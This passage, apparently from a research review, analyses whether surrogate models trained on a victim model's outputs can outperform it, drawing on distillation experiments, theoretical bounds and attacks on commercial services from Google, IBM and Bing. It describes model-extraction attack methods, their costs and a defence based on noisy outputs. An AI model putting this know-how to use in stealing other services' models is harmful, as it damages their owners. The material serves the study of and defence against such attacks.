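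$$\lVert S-f\rVert^2 \le \lVert V-f\rVert^2 - \lVert V-S\rVert^2$$

If the victim's squared error is 0.10 and the average squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the victim's is 0.04, the surrogate's squared error is at most 0.06. Charikar and colleagues published a result of this kind in 2024, according to Zeinalpour and Najafi. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies the same setting with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

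The conditions could roughly hold for a surrogate that trains only a final layer on good pre-trained features, because those features may make the truth easy to express and the victim's mistakes hard to express. If the surrogate can represent the victim exactly, the closest function it can represent is the victim itself, so the guaranteed gain is zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a surrogate can outperform its victim even without better features or a better training routine. Both of their models are linear, use the same inputs, and are trained without a penalty or early stopping. The surrogate's advantage comes from the number of queries. If it has fewer queries than coefficients, many solutions fit the victim's answers exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

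In the two-direction example used earlier for ridge regression, the true coefficients were 1 and 0, and a model without a penalty learned 1 and 0.4. Suppose a thief sends that model a single query with the values 3 and 1. The model returns 3.4, and the smallest coefficients that produce this output are 1.02 and 0.34. If new inputs vary equally in both directions, a copy with these coefficients has a squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.160 for the victim. With a second query in a different direction, the thief would recover the victim's coefficients exactly, including the 0.4 that came from noise.

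Zeinalpour and Najafi test their models on inputs that vary in the same way as the training inputs, which makes improvement harder in this small example. They calculate the exact range of query counts in which the student outperforms the teacher. This range depends on the noise and on how quickly the strengths of the directions fall off. With too few queries the student learns too little, and with too many it usually copies the teacher's noise. They connect this to Busbridge and colleagues' language models, in which larger students lost their lead as the training data grew. Giving a surrogate the victim's training routine therefore wouldn't remove every difference between them unless the number of training examples also matched.

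### Augmentation and the length of training

Even with the same architecture and the same true labels, a network's accuracy can vary widely with its training routine. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained many ResNet-50s on ImageNet and varied the optimiser, the number of passes over the data and the use of mixup, which augments the data by blending two images, for example 70% of a cat photograph with 30% of a dog photograph. They also trained ResNet-50s on the probabilities produced by a much larger pre-trained teacher that scored 83.0%. All the networks in the table started from random weights.

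| Labels and routine | 90 passes | 300 passes | 1,200 passes | 4,800 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, SGD | 76.59% | 76.38% | 74.93% | 73.48% |
| True labels, SGD and mixup | 76.18% | 78.06% | 75.01% | 71.40% |
| True labels, Adam | 74.92% | 74.55% | 73.47% | 70.66% |
| True labels, Adam and mixup | 76.17% | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% |
| Teacher, one stored answer per image | 76.45% | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% |
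| Teacher, new answer for every altered image | 78.00% | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are optimisers. In the four rows with true labels, accuracy ranges from 70.66% to 78.15%, a spread of about 7.5 points, which is roughly twice the Caltech256 surrogate's lead. An owner who had trained with SGD for 4,800 passes could have gained three points by stopping much sooner, but the difference between 90 and 300 passes was only 0.2 points. If fine-tuning on Caltech256 behaves similarly, the victim's learning rate in *Knockoff Nets*, which was ten times its surrogate's, probably matters more than its training for twice as many passes.

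The row with one stored answer per image is the most relevant to a thief, who would normally query the victim once for each image. In that row, soft labels from a far better model were no more useful than the true labels, with best scores of 78.11% and 78.15% respectively.

The teacher's answers became much more useful when the student got a new one for every altered image. A heavily cropped or blended photograph may no longer match its original label, but a teacher that sees the altered image can give a suitable answer. The student could then train for thousands of passes without overfitting, and it was still improving after 4,800.

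With this method, a student outperformed its larger teacher. On Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, the student scored 83.29% after 100 passes through the training data and 87.20% after 3,000, compared with 86.24% for the teacher. The best ResNet-50 trained on true labels scored 74.56% from random weights and 85.05% with pre-training. The teacher's answers therefore provided something that the true labels and pre-training did not. On datasets of pets and scenes, the student roughly tied with its teacher, leading by 0.03 and 0.04 points. On flowers, it was still 0.9 points behind after a million passes.

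Few attackers could copy this routine, because it would cost up to about $200,000. The experiment uses about 68,000 training images from Food-101, so 3,000 passes with a new answer each time would take about 200 million queries. Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that image services charged about a tenth of a cent per query in 2023, with discounts for large volumes.

Beyer and colleagues also show that the value of pre-training depends on the rest of the training routine. After 30 passes on ImageNet, a student that started from pre-trained weights scored 77.52%, and one that started from random weights scored 73.89%. After 4,800 passes, the student that started from random weights was ahead, 82.18% to 81.45%. So the CIFAR-10 owner in *Attackers Can Do Better* might have closed the gap without pre-training. Pham and colleagues' ResNet-18, a smaller network, scored 97.16% on CIFAR-10 with true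 labels and heavy augmentation, which is higher than the winning surrogate's score.

Long training with a teacher doesn't always help. Busbridge and colleagues point out that their results with language models contradict those of Beyer and colleagues. With a very large amount of text, students of a well-chosen teacher only matched models trained on the text itself, and students of other teachers did worse. One likely reason is that Busbridge and colleagues used no augmentation, so the teacher had no altered inputs to relabel.

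### The stopping point and the owner's aims

A student's accuracy often peaks before training ends. In Burns and colleagues' preference task, students much larger than their teachers improved at first, then began to get worse well before they had seen every example once. They were learning their teachers' errors.

On the language tasks, stopping training when the model did best on the true labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when it did best on the weak labels. A thief usually has only the victim's labels, which can show when the copy agrees best with the victim but not when it is most accurate. Researchers who use true labels to decide when to stop training a surrogate therefore give it help that most thieves would lack, and if they use the test set to decide, they also exaggerate its accuracy.

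An owner may also have had aims other than accuracy. An owner might choose SimpleNet because its small size makes it cheap to run, but a pre-trained ResNet-34 surrogate beat it by 4.5 points. An owner might also train a victim to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. This training often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, so a surrogate trained only for accuracy on those inputs could score higher on them while being much easier to fool.

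### The missing control

To separate the effect of the routine from the effect of the labels, researchers would need to train the victim's architecture on the victim's own training images with every combination of routine and kind of label. Retraining it only on the true labels with the surrogate's routine isn't enough, because the effect of the labels depends on the routine. On ImageNet, long training and mixup did little for students trained on true labels but helped a great deal when a teacher labeled every altered image.

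| | True labels | Victim's class names | Victim's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's routine | A (the victim) | B | C |
| Surrogate's routine | D (the missing control) | E | F |

The Caltech256 surrogate belongs in cell F and the winning CIFAR-10 surrogate in cell E. If each letter stands for the average accuracy in its cell, the lead of a surrogate trained on probabilities splits into three parts:

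$$F - A = (D-A) + (E-D) + (F-E)$$

*D* − *A* is the gain from the routine with true labels. *E* − *D* is the effect of replacing the true labels with the victim's class names, which may remove some labelling mistakes and add others. *F* − *E* is the effect of using the victim's probabilities instead of its class names. The next table gives the most likely interpretation of each main outcome.

| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
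|---|---|
| D and F are equal, and both are above A | The surrogate's routine produced the lead, and the owner could have had it too |
| D equals A, while E and F are equal and higher | The victim's class names are cleaner than the original labels |
| D and E equal A, while C and F are higher | The victim's probabilities help with either routine |
| C, D and E equal A, and only F is higher | The probabilities help only in combination with the surrogate's routine |
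| F beats the original victim but not the average of A | The original victim was an unlucky training run |

For the CIFAR-10 surrogate, three cells are roughly known: 93.61% for A, about 97.14% for D and 96.67% for E. The routine adds about 3.5 points, and the victim's class names lower accuracy by about half a point. For Caltech256, the published figures are 78.8% for A and 82.6% for F. Shafran and colleagues' comparison of label types suggests that D would be close to F, but they give no exact figure for D.

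If F turns out higher than E, adding a cell that uses the surrogate's routine with label smoothing would help to explain why. Label smoothing often helped more than a teacher's probabilities in the tests by Mason-Williams and colleagues. If this cell matched F, softer labels alone could explain the gain from the probabilities. If F were still higher, the victim's probabilities would be adding information about the images.

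Each cell needs several runs with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With *s* = 0.5 points and five runs per cell, this is about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of one point. The victim should also be retrained for each seed, because random variation in a single victim's training would affect all of its surrogates. Several runs would also show how much the copies differ in ways other than accuracy. Baltz and colleagues found that equally faithful surrogates can differ in how fairly they treat different groups of people.

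Six cells with five seeds each would require 30 networks. Oliynyk and colleagues trained 540 surrogates for their study, so the cost is modest.

If the routine explains the lead, researchers could then swap its parts one at a time to find out which one matters, starting with pre-training and the learning rate. They should swap in both directions, adding parts of the surrogate's routine to the victim's and removing them from the surrogate's, because the parts can interact. In the 4,800-pass runs on ImageNet, mixup raised accuracy by 5.9 points with Adam and lowered it by 2.1 points with SGD. Both routines should also get the same amount of tuning on images kept separate from the test set. Otherwise the surrogate might lead only because someone tried more settings for it than for the victim.

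## New data, several victims and language models

The victim's owner could also have used a better training routine, but some thieves have information that the owner did not use, such as text from a field the victim never trained on or the answers of a competing service. More data isn't always enough. In *Knockoff Nets*, the bird surrogate performed worse than its victim even with a larger pool of images. Xu and colleagues outperformed their victims by using unlabelled text from the same field as the test.

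### Surrogates trained for a new field

Xu and colleagues first trained two victims on 25,000 long film reviews to tell positive from negative sentiment. One was BERT, a language model pre-trained on general text, and the other was RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind with better pre-training. In their scenario, the thief wants a classifier for short film reviews or for financial texts, and has 6,920 unlabelled short reviews and 1,413 unlabelled financial texts. Each victim labelled these texts, and a BERT surrogate trained on its answers. The surrogates' scores are averages over five runs.

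| Model | Short film reviews | Financial texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT victim | 87.92% | 74.94% |
| Its surrogate | 90.13% | 83.59% |
| RoBERTa victim | 89.40% | 80.00% |
| Its surrogate | 90.72% | 88.76% |
| Surrogate of both victims | 91.57% | 90.53% |
| BERT trained on true labels | 91.49% | 97.72% |

The BERT victim and its surrogate had the same architecture, and the surrogate scored 2.2 points higher on short reviews and 8.7 points higher on financial texts. The standard errors of these leads, calculated as for *Knockoff Nets*, are about 1.0 points for the short reviews (1,821 test texts) and 2.9 points for the financial texts (396 test texts). Chance is unlikely to explain either lead, though the lead on short reviews is only about two standard errors.

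But the comparison favours the surrogates because they had trained on the same kind of text as the test. Xu and colleagues did not test any of the surrogates on long film reviews, the victims' own task.

On short reviews, the surrogate copied from both victims scored higher than a model trained on true labels, but only by one or two reviews.

The gains were smaller in German-to-English translation. The victims were a small and a large Transformer, the standard architecture for translation, trained on 4.5 million pairs of general sentences. The surrogates were all small Transformers trained on the victims' translations of legal texts or the Koran. The scores are in BLEU.

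| Model | Legal texts | Koran |
|---|---|---|
| Small victim | 23.33 | 9.82 |
| Its surrogate | 23.82 | 10.04 |
| Large victim | 24.33 | 10.33 |
| Its surrogate | 25.48 | 10.30 |
| Surrogate of both victims | 25.74 | 10.48 |
| Small model trained on human translations | 38.52 | 19.49 |

Xu and colleagues write that all their surrogates outperformed their victims, but the large victim scored a negligible 0.03 higher than its surrogate on the Koran. On legal texts, the small victim's surrogate closed only 3% of the gap between its victim and the model trained on human translations, compared with 38% for BERT on financial texts. This is probably because a surrogate can't learn a legal term from a victim that can't translate it, whereas a sentiment classifier has only a few possible answers and will often give the right one.

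### How a victim's mistakes can cancel out

A surrogate can train on a victim's wrong answers and still be right more often than the victim. Suppose the phrase "profit rose" appears in 100 financial texts, all of them positive. A victim trained only on film reviews hasn't learned the phrase, so it classifies the texts by their other words and labels 70 positive and 30 negative. A surrogate trained on these answers can learn that the phrase usually goes with a positive label. If it relies on the phrase, it correctly labels all 100 texts positive.

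The same process can also make the surrogate less accurate than the victim. If the victim treats "costs fell" as bad news and labels 70 of 100 such texts negative, the surrogate may learn to get all 100 wrong. So new text helps where the victim is usually right and its mistakes follow no pattern.

One of Xu and colleagues' tests of possible defences supports this explanation. They added random noise to the BERT victim's probabilities, and at the highest noise level, the accuracy of the answers customers would get on short reviews fell from 87.92% to 78.06%. A surrogate trained on the noisy answers still scored 87.98%, because much of the noise cancelled out in training.

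Soft labels explain only part of the gains. In the same tests, the surrogate copied from the BERT victim scored 82.03% on financial texts when trained on the victim's full probabilities and 80.25% when trained on class names alone, so it kept about three quarters of its lead over the victim. On short reviews, the scores were 90.44% and 88.58%, and it kept only about a quarter of its lead.

The owner could probably get much the same benefit by labeling financial texts with the victim model and training a new model on those labels. The advantage comes from the new text, which the thief had and the owner did not use.

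### Why the theoretical bound does not predict a win

Xu and colleagues connect their results to the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a model trained on one kind of data works on another. Let $e_{\text{old}}(V)$ be the victim's error rate on its own kind of text and $e_{\text{new}}(S)$ the surrogate's error rate on the new kind. Let $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of old and new texts on which the two models disagree. For a classifier with two possible answers, their bound is

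$$e_{\text{new}}(S) \;\le\; e_{\text{old}}(V) + 2d + \min\big(D_{\text{old}},\, D_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

The bound is based on the fact that the surrogate can be wrong about a text only if the victim is wrong or the two models disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most the victim's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The term 2*d* allows for the change from old texts to new ones.

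If the victim's error rate on old texts is 6%, *d* is 0.1 and the models disagree on 5% of texts, the surrogate's error rate is at most 6 + 20 + 5 = 31%. Training the surrogate to agree with the victim lowers this bound, which is why Xu and colleagues describe the attack as optimising it. The bound is lowest, at 26%, when the two models never disagree on one of the two kinds of text. If they never disagree on the new kind, the surrogate is exactly as accurate as the victim on it, so the bound gives no reason to expect the surrogate to do better.

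The upper limit on the surrogate's error would prove that the surrogate outperforms the victim only if it were lower than the victim's actual error on the new texts. Film reviews and financial documents have almost no texts in common, so *d* is close to 1 and the limit is about 200%, which is far too loose because no error rate can exceed 100%. The geometric inequality from research on weak-to-strong generalisation requires stricter assumptions but is more informative, because disagreement with the victim lowers its limit on the surrogate's error.

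### Learning from several victims

A thief can query competing services and train one surrogate on all their answers. If $p^{(k)}$ is the answer from victim *k* and *q* is the surrogate's, the average loss over *K* victims is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p^{(k)}, q\big) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{(k)},\; q\Big)$$

The two sides are equal because cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so training on each text once per victim gives the same loss as training on the victims' average answer. Xu and colleagues tried both on short reviews, and the surrogates scored 91.57% and 91.58%.

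Averaging helps when the victims make different mistakes. Suppose two texts are both positive. One victim gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.90 of being positive, and the other gives them 0.80 and 0.45. Each victim gets one text wrong, but the averages are 0.60 and 0.675, so the combined answer is right both times.

More generally, suppose the error in each victim's probability has variance σ² and the errors of any two victims have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

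$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging the outputs of two victims halves the variance if their errors are unrelated, reduces it by a quarter if the correlation is 0.5, and doesn't reduce it if they always make the same errors. Companies that collect their own data and design their own models are likely to have less correlated errors, which, as Xu and colleagues note, makes their services more useful to a thief.

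Xu and colleagues tested the effect of averaging without adding labelled data. They split the long film reviews into four parts and trained a BERT victim on each. These victims scored between 84.51% and 86.60% on short reviews. A surrogate copied from all four scored 89.18%, compared with 87.92% for a victim trained on all the reviews and 88.58% for that victim's own surrogate. The approach worked less well for legal translation, where the surrogate copied from four small victims scored 22.97 BLEU and the victim trained on all the data scored 23.33.

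A surrogate copied from several victims should also have to beat their combined answer, because the thief could use that instead. Xu and colleagues compare their surrogates only with the individual victims. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, students trained to imitate an ensemble beat the single networks but not the ensemble, and the same could be true of these surrogates.

### Commercial services

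Xu and colleagues then attacked real services, whose training data and architecture they did not know. They queried Google and IBM for sentiment analysis, and Google and Bing for translation. The first two rows of the table give accuracy, and the last two give BLEU scores.

| Text | Google | Its surrogate | IBM or Bing | Its surrogate | Surrogate of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.62% | 88.26% | 87.26% | 89.17% | 89.75% |
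| Financial texts | 68.35% | 83.85% | 58.73% | 85.01% | 89.82% |
| Legal texts | 30.43 | 31.99 | 34.22 | 35.45 | 34.94 |
| Koran | 14.31 | 14.63 | 13.24 | 13.71 | 15.25 |

All eight surrogates that copied a single service outperformed it. IBM's surrogate gained 26 points on financial texts, even though the service itself got only 59% of the test texts right. Many of IBM's mistakes were probably random enough to cancel out. Combining the services helped in every case except legal translation, where Google was much weaker than Bing and lowered the surrogate's score.

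The attacks were cheap. Translating two million legal sentences with Bing cost about $3,400, whereas Xu and colleagues estimate that human translations would have cost $1.6 million.

Pre-training may also explain part of the translation surrogates' lead, as it did for the CIFAR-10 surrogate that beat its victim. The translation surrogates started from mBART, a model pre-trained on text in many languages, which had worked better than ordinary Transformers in early tests.

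### Surrogates that stayed behind

In earlier thefts from Google and Bing, the surrogates did not outperform the originals. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each service and trained large Transformers on the German translations. On news articles, the surrogates of Google and Bing each scored 0.5 BLEU lower than the originals, and the surrogate of a third service, Systran, scored 0.2 lower. On transcripts of talks, a kind of text the surrogates had not trained on, they scored between 0.6 and 0.9 BLEU lower.

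The difference probably comes mainly from the test. News is a common use for a general translation service, so the thief's sentences offered little that the services didn't already handle well. The researchers also used Transformers without mBART's pre-training and translated in the opposite direction, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

In a smaller experiment with the researchers' own victims, one surrogate did slightly outperform its victim on news. The victim, trained on talks, scored 34.6 BLEU on talks and 19.8 on news. The surrogate, which had the same architecture and training sentences, scored 34.4 and 19.9. The researchers suspected that distillation had acted as a regulariser, but a lead of 0.1 BLEU is too small to need an explanation. Three other surrogates of this victim, which differed from it in architecture, training sentences or both, scored lower than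 it on news.

In their ImageNet experiment, Jagielski and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the victim's labels produced a better classifier than ImageNet's own labels did. They weren't trying to beat the victim, which had far more information than the thief, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' experiments.

Training on the victim's probabilities for all the ImageNet pictures raised a 200-layer surrogate's top-five accuracy by only about half a point. With a tenth of the pictures, the gain was larger, from 83.50% to 84.81%. Jagielski and colleagues then rotated the other nine tenths, without using their labels, and trained the surrogate to predict each picture's rotation, which raised its accuracy to 86.17%. The unlabelled pictures helped about as much as the victim's probabilities had, but the surrogate was still 11 points below the victim.

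A similar test on CIFAR-10 used MixMatch, a method that trains a network on a few labelled pictures and on its own predictions for the rest. With only 250 queries, MixMatch raised the surrogate's accuracy from 53.35% to 87.98%. With 4,000 queries, the surrogate reached 93.29%, while the victim scored 95.75%. The unlabelled pictures came from the victim's training set, so the victim had already been trained on all of them with their true labels.

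### Language models trained on another model's answers

Developers often train a language model (the student) on answers generated by a stronger one (the teacher). They collect questions, have the teacher generate its reasoning and answer for each, and continue the student's training on this text, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This method doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a thief can use it through an ordinary paid service.

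In the best-documented cases, the student still trails its teacher after this step and overtakes it only with help from another source. In *Llama-Nemotron*, Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 253-billion-parameter model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the student when its own answer to a question matched the known correct one. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

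| Test | Teacher | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 74.6 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 60.6 | 66.3 |

The student's clearest lead is the 4.5 points on science questions. Its 2.5-point lead on AIME 2025 is less than one problem, because the test has only 30, although the score averages several attempts. The student was behind the teacher on MATH500 and on Arena Hard, which tests how well people like a model's answers. On Arena Hard, the student scored 87.0 and the teacher 92.0. Bercovich and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep partly by its scores on some of the reasoning tests, which tends to exaggerate those scores.

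The correct answers used in reinforcement learning did not come from DeepSeek-R1. They play the same role as true labels in image classification, and a thief would need them or another way to check answers. The training also took about 140,000 hours of processor time. A fair control would give DeepSeek-R1 the same additional training, which might put it ahead again.

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to turn a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, into two teachers, one for mathematics and one for programming. When they fine-tuned the original Qwen3-4B on both teachers' written answers, as a thief would, it averaged 44.3% on four mathematics tests and 60.8% on three programming tests. The teachers scored 46.0% and 61.2% on their own subjects.

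The student overtook its teachers when the researchers trained it to exaggerate what reinforcement learning had changed. If $p_0$ is the original model's probability for a piece of text and $p_T$ the teacher's, the student's target is proportional to

$$p_T\left(\frac{p_T}{p_0}\right)^{a-1}$$

The student copies the teacher when *a* = 1, and a larger value moves it further away from the original model in the direction the teacher moved. Suppose the original model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the teacher gives them 0.40 and 0.60. With *a* = 1.25, the student's target for the first continuation is about 0.46.

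At this setting, separate students of the two teachers averaged 48.0% in mathematics and 62.1% in programming. A single student trained on both teachers scored 47.7% and 62.0%, and beat each teacher in that teacher's own subject. More reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9%, so the student's lead isn't fully explained by the teacher having had too little training. Larger values of *a* could make training unstable and lower the scores.

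A thief could rarely use this method. It requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student generates, and it worked this well only when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student. With a separate 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7% in mathematics, Qwen3-4B reached only 45.3%.

### Stronger students and filtered answers

A better starting model can help a student learn more from the same answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two students on the 30-billion-parameter teacher's answers. In mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 8.8% to 13.5%, and the 4-billion-parameter student improved from 15.4% to 35.1%. Both started out weaker than the teacher and remained well below it.

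Bercovich and colleagues argue that distillation always limits a student to its teacher's level, and that this matters most when the student started from a more capable model. But in the weak-to-strong experiments, strong pre-trained students outperformed weak teachers without being given the correct answers, so the limit isn't a general rule. It may still hold when the teacher is one of the strongest models available, since few students would know much that the teacher doesn't.

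Removing the teacher's wrong answers before training might also improve the student. Lee and Liang found that such a filter determined whether a model improved when it learned from its own solutions. Filtering seems to matter less when the teacher is a strong, separate model. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer mathematics questions and trained students on sets of 31,600 answers selected in different ways. Students trained on randomly chosen answers averaged 41.6% across eight tests, while those trained on answers that another language model had checked averaged 40.0%. Training on all 63,200 answers without a filter gave 41.9%.

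They found no filter worth using in programming or science either. Perhaps most of DeepSeek-R1's answers were already right, or its wrong ones still contained useful reasoning. A filter can also remove the hardest questions, where the teacher makes the most mistakes and the student has the most to learn. Collecting more answers from the teacher was more useful than filtering them, and taking up to 16 for each question was an effective way to enlarge the training set.

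### Whether the best model makes the best teacher

Guha and colleagues also compared teachers, using the same questions and the same 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, even though DeepSeek-R1 had the best test scores of the teachers. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming test and by 8 and 23 points on two science tests.

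| Teacher | Student trained on programming answers | Student trained on mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 30.6% |

These are averages over eight tests, with standard errors of about half a point, so QwQ-32B's advantage is unlikely to be chance. QwQ-32B comes from the same model family as the student, which may have made its answers easier to imitate. The style of the answers could matter too. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as generally more detailed than that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Its experiments use students from two model families, which can help show whether a teacher is good in general or only suits a particular student.

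A model can also be trained specifically to teach. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher model both the question and the correct solution, and rewarded it for explanations that helped a student model understand the solution. Students trained on its explanations outperformed those trained on answers from far larger models. The teacher didn't have to solve the problems, so its explanations could be more useful than its problem-solving ability would suggest. A thief can't count on this, because a commercial model's owner has no reason to train it to be easy to copy.

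Using a better teacher also doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform it. Guha and colleagues trained their final 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million of QwQ-32B's answers. The student solved 53.3% of the AIME 2025 problems and 53.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. QwQ-32B scored 65.8% and 58.8% in Bercovich and colleagues' tests, though differences in test settings could account for some of the gap.

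### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). DeepSeek was among the six, and the US government alleged that China's government knew about the practice, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. In July, the ministry had claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models,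 according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). None of these reports gives evidence that an accused company's model outperforms the model it allegedly copied. Even if one did, its lead could come from the company's own data and reinforcement learning, and measuring how much the American model's answers contributed would require training a version without them.
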